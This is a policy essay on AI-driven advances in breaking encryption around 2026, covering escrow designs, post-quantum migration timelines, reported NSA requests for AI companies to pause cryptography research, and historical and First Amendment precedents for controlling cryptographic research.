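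Mihir Bellare and Shafi Goldwasser found a flaw, which they called early recovery, in some later versions of the idea. In these versions, the government could do the computationally heavy search for thousands of users before receiving the escrowed parts of their keys, then read their messages as soon as it received those parts.

"Crypto crumple zones", which Charles Wright and Mayank Varia proposed in 2018, involve no escrowed key at all. Anyone can decrypt a message by solving two puzzles:

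- An entry puzzle costs between $100 million and several billion dollars, but an agency has to solve it only once. It uses the weakness behind Logjam, namely that most of the work of breaking Diffie-Hellman depends on the shared prime.
- A separate puzzle for each message costs between $1,000 and $1 million, depending on the design. It requires trying many inputs to a hash function.

The entry puzzle is meant to keep out criminals and smaller governments, and the second puzzle is meant to stop a rich government from reading everything. Police need no help from the company, and there is no master key to steal. However, the design gives China the same access as the United States, at the same price.

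The table shows what would happen if somebody found an attack that saved 10 or 20 bits. It assumes a machine that tries a billion Lotus keys a second.

| Bits saved | Crumple-zone message priced at $1 million | Lotus key, for the NSA | Lotus key, for anyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000,000 | 18 minutes | 585 years |
| 10 | $977 | 1 second | 208 days |
| 20 | $0.95 | 0.001 seconds | 5 hours |

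An agency with $100 million to spend on decryption could read 100 messages at the original price of $1 million each. An attack that saved 10 bits would cut the price to about $1,000, so the same budget would cover about 102,000 messages. The price would no longer be much of a safeguard against mass surveillance, even though the law had not changed and the public might not know.

The crumple-zone puzzle based on Diffie-Hellman is more at risk than the one based on hash functions. Hash functions have little regular structure, and the improvements Anthropic reported against two of them, SHA-1 and Poseidon, were less than tenfold. Diffie-Hellman has much more structure, so the entry fee is more likely to fall. If an attack reduced the work by 10 bits, a factor of 1,024, a $1 billion entry fee would drop to about $977,000, which many criminal groups could pay.

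Lotus's design has the opposite weakness, because the NSA's whole advantage depends on a single public key. An attack on the cipher helps the NSA and its rivals equally, so the agency's advantage stays at a factor of 2^24, or nearly 17 million. But anyone who broke the public key could recover the 24 bits from every message and would then face the same 18-minute search as the NSA.

Designers can respond with stronger encryption, but it protects only new messages. A message that somebody recorded last year keeps its old encryption, and every later discovery about how to break that encryption makes the message easier to read.

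### Harvest now, decrypt later

The same problem affects recorded traffic that uses ordinary encryption. The cryptographer Michele Mosca described the danger with a simple inequality. Let *x* be the number of years that data must stay secret, *y* the number of years needed to migrate to new encryption, and *z* the number of years until somebody can break the old kind. Some data is exposed if

*x* + *y* > *z*.

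A manufacturer whose designs must stay secret for 8 years might plan a four-year migration from the start of 2027 to 31 December 2030. Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026) gives the same end date as the deadline for new key-exchange methods in the most important federal systems.

The designs must stay secret for 8 years and the migration takes 4, so they are safe if the break is 15 years away. If an AI discovery brings the break forward to the end of 2036, 10 years away, designs sent in 2027 and 2028 will no longer matter by then, but those sent in 2029 and 2030 will. The company could protect them by finishing the migration in two years instead of four. If the break were only 5 years away, even an instant migration would be too late for some designs, because a rival may already have recorded them.

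A company can usually do little about how long its secrets matter, so it has to shorten the migration. Migrations are often slow. Hurst cites DNSSEC, a system of signatures that protects internet addresses from forgery. The US government told agencies to adopt it by December 2009, and nearly 17 years later NIST can still find federal domains without it. Power grids, hospitals and water companies may be slower still. R Street Institute notes that critical infrastructure is highly interconnected and often privately owned, and that its operators differ widely in money and skills.

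Signatures delay the migration to post-quantum cryptography for a different reason. A phone checks other certificates against a list of root certificates that it trusts. Adding a post-quantum root does not protect a phone that still accepts an old one, because an attacker who can forge certificates under the old root can impersonate a bank. The migration is complete only when the phone stops trusting the old roots.

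Mosca's inequality treats the break as a single date, but the first practical attack may cost millions of dollars per key, so a foreign ministry could be exposed years before an ordinary manufacturer. Both have to guess the date because the companies and agencies that know most about the new attacks are keeping the details secret. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in March 2026, before the public warnings, Google recommended finishing the upgrade by 2029. Britain told organisations in December to keep to their existing timetable, with the most important work due by the start of 2031. Soghoian warns that a rushed upgrade can take important systems offline.

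Keeping the attack secret may delay criminals, but it also prevents everyone else from judging whether to follow Britain's timetable or Anthropic's.

### Do governments still need access laws?

If governments can break encryption more cheaply, they have less need to make companies weaken it. An agency that can pay to decrypt a suspect's recorded messages does not need Apple or WhatsApp to keep a key or add an access feature to everyone's phone. The price also limits surveillance as long as it stays high, because an agency that pays $1 million a conversation will choose its targets carefully. An agency with an escrowed key can read each additional conversation for almost nothing.

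This argument is stronger for foreign intelligence than for policing. The NSA can use an attack in secret for years, but it would be reluctant to share its best method with a local police force for a drugs case, because a defence lawyer might ask to see it.

Police would also gain little access to the data they complain about most. A locked phone protects its contents with symmetric encryption, which AI has barely weakened. Signal added post-quantum protection to its key exchange in 2023 and Apple's iMessage followed in 2024, so an attack on elliptic curves alone would not open new conversations that use this protection. Much of the newly readable data would be older recorded traffic and connections to online services that have not upgraded. Police with a warrant can already get a lot of the data in those connections from the companies.

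Other governments and criminals can use the same discoveries. According to VandeHei, US intelligence officials feared in part that China might steal the AI companies' work, which the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause. Schneier expects such a pause to help for only a few months, until models that anyone can download catch up. Foreign attackers could therefore soon read American messages with the same methods that give an American agency new access to foreign ones.

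Cheaper codebreaking also makes escrowed keys more dangerous. Suppose breaking one public key costs $1 million. If each conversation uses a new one, reading 1,000 conversations costs $1 billion. But if a recovery agent's public key protects a copy of every session key, as in the designs of the late 1990s, an attacker who breaks that key for $1 million can read all of the agent's customers' messages. Abelson and colleagues warned in 1997 that thieves would target such keys, but mainly expected them to break in or bribe somebody. An attacker who can calculate the agent's private key from its public key doesn't need to do either, and may leave no trace.

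The new attacks may eventually increase demand for access laws, because they give users a reason to replace the encryption that agencies have just learned to break. After EFF built its DES Cracker, users similarly moved from 56-bit keys to 128-bit keys, which no agency can find by trial and error. Once most systems use post-quantum methods, agencies will lose much of the access they gained from AI, except to old recordings, and police will again complain that they can't read encrypted data.

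A government that responded with a new escrow law would need public-key encryption to protect the escrowed keys. It would probably choose ML-KEM, which is based on structured lattices. Anthropic now trusts these lattices less, and CIRG expects researchers to attack them more effectively.

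## Government control of cryptographic research, in the 1970s and in 2026

When AI companies found weaknesses in encryption in 2026, the US government tried to slow the research. It had also tried this in the late 1970s, when university researchers began publishing work on cryptography that the NSA would have preferred to keep secret. Officials had no law written for the purpose, so they used export rules, patent law and research grants before settling for a voluntary review of papers.

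### A letter about arms exports

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, a professional society for engineers that was about to hold a symposium with several papers on cryptography. Meyer warned that presenting the papers might expose the authors and the society to prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act. He gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA, according to Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), an account for a National Academies panel.

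Export law covered technical information about weapons as well as the weapons themselves, and encryption was on the munitions list, so the law applied to lectures on encryption. If a foreigner in the audience learned such information, the speaker had arguably exported it. The National Research Council committee later confirmed that officials had used this reasoning to restrict academic work at open meetings inside the United States.

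The IEEE held the symposium anyway. Some professors gave their graduate students' talks so that their universities would support the speaker in any court case. At MIT, the inventors of RSA waited for lawyers to look into the matter before mailing their paper to the thousands of magazine readers who had asked for it. The government prosecuted nobody. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's new director, denied that the agency was trying to suppress scholarship, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

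Meyer's letter still made researchers cautious, because nobody could be sure he was wrong. A 1981 study for NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, listed unsettled problems that included a possible "chilling effect" on related research and the question of whether any statute authorised such controls.

### Secrecy orders on two inventions

Patent law gave officials a much clearer power to impose secrecy. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device that one of its professors, George Davida, had invented. Six months later the Patent Office told Davida that he could be fined $10,000 and imprisoned for two years if he disclosed the device's principles to anyone but federal agents. It did not explain why, how long the secrecy would last or how to appeal. Carl Nicolai and two other engineers in Seattle received a similar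 order for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell.

The Patent Office had no real say in either case. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, it had to issue a secrecy order whenever a defence agency concluded that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", and it could not lift the order until the agency agreed. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1980) reports that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate. Inventors could claim compensation, but they had filed only 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand orders the military's patent board had requested.

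Davida and Nicolai objected publicly. After protests and wide press coverage, the government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and the Seattle order in October. Most inventors did not get their orders withdrawn, and between 4,100 and 5,100 orders were in force at any time during the 1960s and 1970s.

The law is still in force, but it applies only to people who seek a patent. The committee noted that an inventor outside the defence world could either publish an idea and give up ownership of it, or apply for a patent and risk losing control of it. That choice is hard for someone who wants to sell a scrambler. But an academic who mainly wants readers can publish, and a company that has found a way to break a cipher has little reason to patent it.

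### The dispute over Adleman's grant

Many cryptographers needed government money, usually from the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research. In 1975 one of them asked whether only the NSA was allowed to fund cryptography. The foundation's lawyers found no basis for thinking so. In May 1977, after a visit from two NSA representatives, the foundation agreed to send the agency cryptography proposals for comment, but said it would not accept unexplained objections.

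In the summer of 1980 Inman wrote to the foundation about proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of RSA's three inventors. The NSA had decided that publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security, and it suggested that both men talk to the agency about funding instead. Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* describes the surprise of finding the story on the front page of *The New York Times*, under the headline "Science Agency Blocks Funds to Aid Research on Computer Coding."

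Which agency paid for research could affect whether the government had the power to classify it. Under President Carter's 1978 order on classified information, officials could not classify private research that used no secret material unless the government acquired a property interest in it. NSA funding could have given the government that interest, and the NSA, unlike the National Science Foundation, had the authority to classify.

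The foundation funded Adleman itself in December 1980, on the condition that he report anything that might need classifying and hold back publication for up to 60 days while officials reviewed it. If they classified the work, he had to help secure all his notes. MIT, where Rivest worked, objected to these terms, saying they were unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. The two sides agreed on different wording, and Rivest got his grant in September 1981, more than a year after Inman's letter.

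### Inman's case and Davida's dissent

Inman argued in 1979 that unrestrained public discussion of cryptology posed a "very real and critical danger" to the NSA's work. The agency had three worries about published research:

- Foreign governments might adopt ciphers that the NSA could not break.
- They might learn that the ciphers they already used were weak, and replace them.
- They might learn something that helped them break American codes.

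The last worry was serious because governments replace cipher machines slowly. According to Wallerstein, some American equipment still in use in 1982 dated from shortly after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing systems to last until 2030. A single paper could shorten the life of thousands of machines. But Wallerstein also mentions the concern that too much secrecy could leave American businesses, which increasingly depended on electronic communications, without good protection against fraud or sabotage.

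In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to look for a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They considered compulsory review of all cryptography papers and rejected it, partly because they had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the NSA really needed. In 1981 they recommended a voluntary trial instead:

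1. The NSA invites authors to send it their papers at the same time as they send them to a journal.
2. It promptly returns each paper with any changes, cuts or delays it wants, and explains them as far as it can.
3. An author who disagrees can go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
4. The author and the journal may ignore the result.

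Davida was the only member to dissent. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems, so the NSA's interest might spread to much of mathematics and computing. He also feared that voluntary review would be a first step towards compulsory review, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that controls were necessary.

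In practice the review was mild. By 1982 about 46 papers had gone through it. The NSA thought two of them had implications for national security, and it settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. This is encouraging, but the conditions were unusually favorable. The field had only a few dozen researchers, who mostly knew each other and published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood the work at least as well as they did.

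The NSA was not entirely satisfied, because a paper sent to a journal and the agency on the same day might already be circulating by the time the agency objected. It particularly feared that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, could get out this way and do serious damage.

In 1989 Xerox held back a paper on new ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected. The paper became public anyway when a copy reached John Gilmore, a programmer who later helped found EFF, and he posted it on the internet.

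Inman came to doubt his early approach. *An Early History of the Crypto Wars* (Sean, 2015), a post for the security company F-Secure, quotes him as saying that he should have asked how quickly the researchers could make their systems available. Nobody can prove that earlier civilian encryption would have been worth the lost intelligence, but Inman's change of mind is significant because he had made the strongest case for restraint.

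### The pauses of 2026

VandeHei reports that from the summer of 2026 onwards Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, that their models were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption, and these disclosures stayed secret for months.

On 3 December *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, adds that, according to the newspaper, the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. Three days later Reuters reported that Google had paused too, and that the NSA had shown the companies proposed rules with three main parts:

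- People in the AI industry would need a US security clearance to do sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get the first look at significant codebreaking results.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

The evidence for these claims varies a lot.

| Claim | Who has said so |
|---|---|
| Companies found weaknesses in cryptography now in use and told the government | The companies and the government, publicly |
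| Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to their models | The two companies, publicly |
| The NSA asked for a pause | Unnamed sources, to several news organisations |
| Google's work stopped in November | Reuters's two unnamed sources |
| Anthropic's work stopped in October | One of those sources |
| The NSA has proposed rules to the companies | Reuters's two unnamed sources |
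| The rules would be legally binding | Nobody; Reuters could not find out |

The request for a pause is very likely real, since three news organisations reported it separately. It is less clear how fully the companies complied, because VandeHei could not establish that all of them had stopped. Anthropic published its four lattice papers on 30 November, so a pause that began in October evidently did not stop it from releasing some results.

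Anthropic and OpenAI have not confirmed the pause. In their joint statement, they describe close consultation with the government on what to disclose and when, but do not mention stopping any research. They call testing a model's codebreaking ability before release "best practice" and cite the argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries. Judging by these remarks, the companies were probably not content with any pause.

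### What could make the rules binding

Reuters could not determine whether the NSA's proposals would become formal requirements, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply, according to its report carried by Geo News. People normally need a security clearance to see the government's secrets, but in this case the companies made the discoveries themselves. The government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science.

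Classification is an awkward fit for the same reason. Like Carter's 1978 order, a 2009 order limits classification to information that the government owns, produces or controls. A report in the NSA's files would qualify, but the company's own notes might not unless it had agreed to treat them as the government's. One of Reuters's sources said that some cryptographers from outside the United States could have their work classified and lose access to it, so at least some people in the companies take the possibility seriously.

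Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Congress has passed no such law for cryptography. Export rules are the most likely substitute, and Reuters notes that the Commerce Department is the agency that has historically used them. Any rule that stops people from publishing mathematics would face a free-speech challenge.

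The NSA may not need a law, at least at first. VandeHei reports that it examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. A company that needs officials' goodwill to release its next product will be reluctant to refuse a request. This gives the NSA more influence than it had over a professor in 1977. It also leaves the public with less to examine, because when a company agrees to a request, there is no order for a court to review.

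### The case for a pause

The main argument for a pause is that it gives people time to replace weak encryption. Even Anthropic and OpenAI expect to need until the first half of 2027 to upgrade their own systems, and most other organisations will take longer. In the meantime, more research could make an impractical attack practical. For example, if a company had an attack that needed 2^110 steps, nobody could carry it out. If another six months of work cut that to 2^80, a rich government might be able to run it, and everyone who had not upgraded would be worse off.

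Keeping the improved attack secret may not be enough, because somebody could steal it. An attack on a cipher may fit into a few pages, and whoever has them doesn't need the model that found it, whereas a rival copying an AI model has to take a very large file and run it on expensive computers. US intelligence officials reportedly feared that China would steal the companies' work. An attack that nobody has written down is much harder to steal, which is a good reason to pause the research and not only its publication.

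Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also thinks the government should make the choice. Geo News quotes him calling codebreaking a "huge national security issue" and saying that officials were right to decide that they should settle "who sees what when". He has a point. It is strange for a private company to own a method for reading much of the world's private traffic, and nobody elected its managers to decide who should have it.

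But Altman's argument supports a decision by the whole government, with all its interests. It does not show that the NSA should decide alone, when it would gain more than any other agency from keeping an attack to itself.

### The case for continuing the research

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, accepts part of the government's argument. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, welcomes closer coordination with security agencies and thinks researchers should disclose dangerous findings carefully, so that people have time to respond. But she objects to slowing discovery. People trust a cipher because many capable researchers have tried to break it and failed, and she doubts that anyone can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption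 products, so she benefits commercially when the public trusts cryptography, though she could also have served that interest by asking for less scrutiny.

Castro, writing for the technology policy think tank ITIF, similarly argues from the defenders' point of view that if American researchers cannot look for weaknesses, American consumers, businesses and government agencies will keep using systems whose flaws somebody else may find.

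The HAWK attack supports both of them, because it came early enough for the designers to withdraw the scheme with almost no disruption for anyone. If a pause had been in force that summer, HAWK might have become a standard, and its weakness might have been discovered only after millions of devices used it.

This suggests treating research on old and new cryptography differently. Officials have already told everyone to replace RSA and elliptic curves, so a faster attack on them would mostly help attackers. But much of the world is about to adopt the post-quantum standards, and a flaw found in them in 2027 will be far easier to fix than one found in 2035. The companies' new safeguards are for attacks on "widely used cryptography", a category that could grow to include the new standards as they spread. According to Reuters, the pause covers AI-powered cryptography research in general, which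 would stop the most useful work as well as the most dangerous.

Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, doubts that the restrictions would work. He told Reuters that foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not, and that the government cannot keep "a monopoly over math". One of Reuters's sources said that Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

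If that estimate is right, a Chinese company would find a given attack about 90 days after an American one could have, whether or not the American company had paused. The pause would help only against theft and leaks, and only for those 90 days, while American defenders would lose the warning that the research might have given them. But the estimate concerns the models' general ability. A Chinese company might take months to think of using its best model on elliptic curves, and an attack that depends on a lucky idea could take much longer to rediscover.

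The proposed clearances would be a problem for American AI companies because they employ cryptographers from all over the world, who generally cannot get a US clearance. Wheatley (2026) reports in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* that experts worry these people would have to stop work even on research they had written themselves. Some would probably take their knowledge to an employer abroad.

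Soghoian also distrusts the NSA, which would get the first look, because, as he told Reuters, outsiders cannot tell whether "the sword or the shield" is in charge there. The agency's record with Dual_EC_DRBG makes this a reasonable worry. But his objection is about who should receive the findings, and a government that took it seriously could give the first look to NIST or to several agencies at once.

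### Disclosing a weakness or keeping it

The US government already has a procedure for deciding what to do with a security flaw that it knows about and the public does not. It is called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, "equities" being officials' word for the competing interests of different agencies. The White House published the current version in November 2017. It works roughly like this:

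1. An agency that learns of a new flaw reports it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies, which have five working days to say whether the flaw matters to them.
3. A review board considers how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, whether anyone can fix it and how useful it is for spying or police work. The board includes the Treasury and the Commerce Department as well as the CIA and the Pentagon.
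4. If the members cannot agree, they vote, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.
5. If the decision is to disclose, officials normally tell the maker within seven working days. If it is to keep the flaw secret, the board reconsiders every year.

The published rules favour disclosure in most cases. The government said it disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year but did not say how many it kept, so outsiders cannot tell how strong that preference is. Soghoian calls the balance between disclosing flaws and keeping them "tilted".

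The NSA used one Windows flaw for about five years before warning Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017. In April somebody published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw. Many users had not installed the fix by May, when the WannaCry attack used the tool to disable computers in British hospitals and many other places. In January 2020 the NSA disclosed another flaw, which let attackers forge elliptic-curve certificates on Windows, and Microsoft fixed it with a single update.

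A weakness in the mathematics of elliptic curves is different because no single company can repair it. Thousands of organisations have to replace the method, which takes years, so a rule about telling the maker within seven days is of little use. The procedure also lets the board tell people how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw, which is more suitable here. The NSA did much the same on 2 December, when it told operators to move to post-quantum methods without explaining why in detail. It is not publicly known whether the board was involved in that decision.

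The procedure is also poorly suited to flaws that companies discover. It governs what officials do with their own knowledge and does not let them order a company to stay silent, so Anthropic could in principle publish an attack that the board had voted to keep secret. Under the rules, agreements with private partners may also limit what the government itself discloses. The pauses of 2026 reportedly came from requests the NSA privately made to a few companies, and it is not publicly known whether the departments that represent banks and businesses had any say.

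The proposed first look would bring companies' findings closer to this procedure, since agencies are supposed to report flaws they learn of. But the NSA would learn of each discovery first, run the secretariat and have a vote on the board. Under the 2017 rules it also takes charge of flaws in any cryptography it has approved, even when another agency finds them. To make the process restrain the NSA, a government would have to send companies' reports to every board member at the same time and set a deadline for making the details public.

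### How far the comparison with the 1970s holds

The discoveries of 2026 came from a handful of companies with very large computers, and these companies are easier to control than the academics of the 1970s were. They have government customers, products that officials can delay and staff who are used to keeping trade secrets. A professor in 1977 could publish a discovery by photocopying it, could advance their career by doing so and could often count on a university's lawyers.

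IBM is therefore a closer precedent than Davida. Its silence about differential cryptanalysis gave the NSA about 16 years before others published the technique, and it did not harm DES users because IBM had designed the cipher to resist the attack. But in 2026 the weaknesses are in systems that people already use, and the NSA may have months before somebody else finds them.

Controlling the companies' own researchers would also not be enough, because the companies sell the tool that does the research, and the HAWK attack showed that its user need not be a specialist. This explains the proposed limits on commercial users, which had no real equivalent in the 1970s. Such limits would be hard to draw well, because a student breaking a weakened cipher for homework, a bank testing its own software and a thief may all type nearly the same request. Models that anyone can download are even harder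 to limit, since their users can remove the safeguards.

Another difference strengthens the government's case for delaying publication. The research that worried Inman was mostly about new ciphers, which protected the public as soon as they were published and mainly harmed the NSA's ability to eavesdrop. An attack exposes the public until people replace the broken method, so delaying its publication is much easier to justify, provided that people use the time to upgrade. The NSA's own interest is also less clear than it was. In the 1970s it plainly wanted less publication to protect its eavesdropping. Now it is urging people to replace the old methods, which will reduce the intelligence it can collect, while asking for early access to attacks that will work until those methods are replaced.

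The NSA's fear of a blockbuster paper came true in 2026, but not in the way it had expected. The companies took their discoveries to the government before publishing them, although no known rule required it. This is good evidence that voluntary reporting can work for the most serious findings. It would be unreliable, however, if the companies learned that reporting a discovery leads to a halt in their research and the loss of their foreign staff, because the next company might then choose not to look for such discoveries or not to report them.

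Davida feared that voluntary review would become compulsory, but in the 1980s it did not. The NSA never gained a general power to review papers, and within a decade the field had grown too large for it to try. The steps taken in 2026 are closer to what he described, and they came much faster. The companies volunteered what they knew in the summer, accepted a request to pause in the autumn and had draft rules to consider by December.

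## Free-speech limits on controlling code and mathematics

If the NSA's draft rules became a ban on publishing codebreaking research, an AI company could challenge them in court. The First Amendment to the US constitution protects freedom of speech, and American judges are especially hostile to prior restraint, a government order that stops people before they publish something. Prosecutors who want to punish people after they publish have to prove a crime, usually to a jury, whereas prior restraint requires no crime. It also keeps the public from seeing the material and judging whether the ban was necessary.

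The Supreme Court established the rule against blocking publication in advance in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), when it struck down a state law that let judges close scandalous newspapers. It allowed a few exceptions, such as stopping a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troop ships in wartime. In 1971 the court refused to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Two justices wrote that the government had to show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

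### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979, *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, asked the Department of Energy to check the facts in an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The author, Howard Morland, was a freelance writer with no access to secrets. Officials asked the magazine not to publish the article, then offered to help rewrite the sensitive parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued the next day.

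In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin granted an injunction on 26 March that stopped a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. He accepted that nobody could build such a bomb in a basement, but thought the article might save a medium-sized country time by helping it avoid approaches that don't work. He also found ideas in the article that he could not find in public sources. Warren reasoned that a mistaken injunction could be corrected later, while mistakenly allowing publication might result in nuclear war, a difference he called the "disparity of risk".

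Warren distinguished the case from the Pentagon Papers partly because those papers were historical and partly because the Atomic Energy Act specifically forbids disclosing bomb designs. No similar act covers unclassified cryptographic ideas that private researchers develop on their own. Warren said he would have granted the injunction even without the act, but a judge might be less willing to do that for a flaw in bank encryption.

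The injunction lasted about six months. Other newspapers printed the information, the government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. No higher court reviewed Warren's reasoning, so it does not bind other judges.

### The Justice Department's 1978 opinion

After an NSA employee warned in 1977 that publishing cryptography papers might break arms-export law, President Carter's science adviser asked the Justice Department whether the Constitution allowed the rules to be used this way. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded in May 1978 that it did not, at least for ideas that scientists and mathematicians had developed without government support. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's short summary, *Constitutionality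 Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography*, the office objected because the rules created a licensing scheme without meaningful safeguards.

The Supreme Court had described such safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. A censor must decide within a short, fixed time, go to court itself if it wants to stop a film, and get a quick ruling. Export licensing had no deadline and no court review. The 1978 opinion suggested that a prepublication review with precise rules and proper safeguards might be lawful.

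The opinion had little effect. Admiral Inman, the NSA's director, told Congress in 1980 that he had argued strongly against it and that it did not bind his agency. The Justice Department had not published it, and in September 1980 the study group designing the voluntary review of papers still had no copy.

The Office of Legal Counsel repeated its objections in 1981 and again in *Revised Proposed International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1984). The office thought the government could require a licence from a company that helped a foreign manufacturer, but not from a university lecturer, or from an engineer who discussed theory at home with foreign friends. It also saw no lawful way to restrict the export of information that was already public. According to another Knight First Amendment Institute summary, the office advised in 1981 that the government could punish far more conduct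 after the fact than it could require a licence for.

### Zimmermann, Karn and the printed page

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released the email encryption program PGP in 1991. Somebody put it on the internet, and copies soon reached other countries. Federal prosecutors in California spent about three years investigating whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. They closed the case in January 1996 without charging him or explaining why, so no court decided whether putting a program on the internet was a crime.

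The export rules did not apply to printed books, so in 1995 MIT Press published PGP's entire source code (the program's human-readable text) as a book. Two years later, volunteers in Europe scanned the printed source code of a newer version and turned it back into a working program.

Philip Karn, an engineer, tested the same gap in court. In 1994 he asked the State Department whether he could export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which printed the source code of several ciphers. The department allowed it because the book was in the public domain, according to EFF's *Legal Cases* archive. But it refused to let him export the same code on a disk without a licence. When Karn cited the Justice Department's opinions, the State Department replied in June 1995 that those opinions concerned information, while the disk held a product that could encrypt.

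The distinction between printed and electronic code was reasonable at the time, because typing or scanning hundreds of pages without an error was slow work. But it could delay a determined foreigner by only a few weeks. In March 1996 a federal judge in Washington ruled against Karn. The judge assumed that the code was speech, but held that the government was regulating what the code did, not what it expressed. The D.C. Circuit sent the case back in *Karn v. U.S. Department of State* (1997) after the government moved encryption to the Commerce Department's list, and no appeals court ever decided the case's free-speech question.

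### Bernstein and Junger

Daniel Bernstein was a graduate student at Berkeley when he wrote Snuffle, which turned a freely exportable hash function into an encryption system subject to export controls. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the code and the paper describing it. He sued in 1995.

Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled for Bernstein in 1996, and again in August 1997 after the government had moved the rules to the Commerce Department. She then suspended her order while the government appealed. On 6 May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld her decision two to one. The majority compared source code to a mathematician's equations and objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion over licences. According to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, Judge Bright joined the majority but acknowledged the dissenter's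 point that source code also controls computers. He also suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

The ruling is famous but has no legal force, because the court withdrew the opinion on 30 September 1999 when it granted the government's request for a rehearing before a larger panel of judges. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the government changed its rules before the rehearing could take place. From January 2000, people could post publicly available encryption source code without a licence if they notified officials. In 2003 a judge dismissed what remained of the case because the government was not threatening to enforce the rules against Bernstein.

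Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. In 1997 officials told him that four of his five programs needed an export licence. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook that contained encryption code, but might need a licence for the electronic version. He sued and lost in the district court. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley*, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The judges sent the question of whether the export rules were lawful back to the district court, because the rules had just changed, and noted that national security can outweigh free speech.

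*Junger* still binds federal district courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. The Supreme Court has never decided whether encryption code is speech, because the government relaxed the rules before a case could reach it.

### Code as expression and code as a tool

Source code can explain a method to a reader, as a recipe does, but a computer can also translate it and run it. The courts in these cases mostly agreed that code could both inform readers and perform a function. They disagreed about how much free-speech protection remained once they considered that function.

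If a rule targets ideas, the government generally has to show a compelling need and prove that no milder rule would do. If it targets what the code does, judges usually apply intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for the government to meet. The rule must serve an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas and must not restrict much more speech than that purpose requires. The government also needs evidence that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural", as the Sixth Circuit put it, quoting the Supreme Court, and that the rule will actually reduce them.

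The law professor Orin Kerr criticised the reasoning in *Junger*. He wrote that the best way to explain a new padlock is to hand somebody the padlock, but that this does not make padlocks speech. His objection is good because almost any object conveys information about itself. The objection is weaker against source code that people publish for others to read, like the ciphers in Schneier's textbook.

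### A proof of a weakness

A paper proving that a cipher is weak is close to pure expression. Whether a person or an AI model found the proof makes no legal difference, because people at the company choose to publish it. To stop publication, the government would probably have to meet the standard from the Pentagon Papers case. That would be difficult because the government's own December 2026 statement reported no "immediate and widespread threat".

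The government would have a better chance if the paper contained a complete attack that needed little computing power and worked on a system hospitals and banks still used. It could then use Warren's argument about the disparity of risk, since a company can publish a delayed paper later but cannot take back a published one. A judge might accept a delay of a few months for urgent repairs, but an open-ended ban would be much harder to defend. Any ban would look pointless once foreign researchers had published the same attack.

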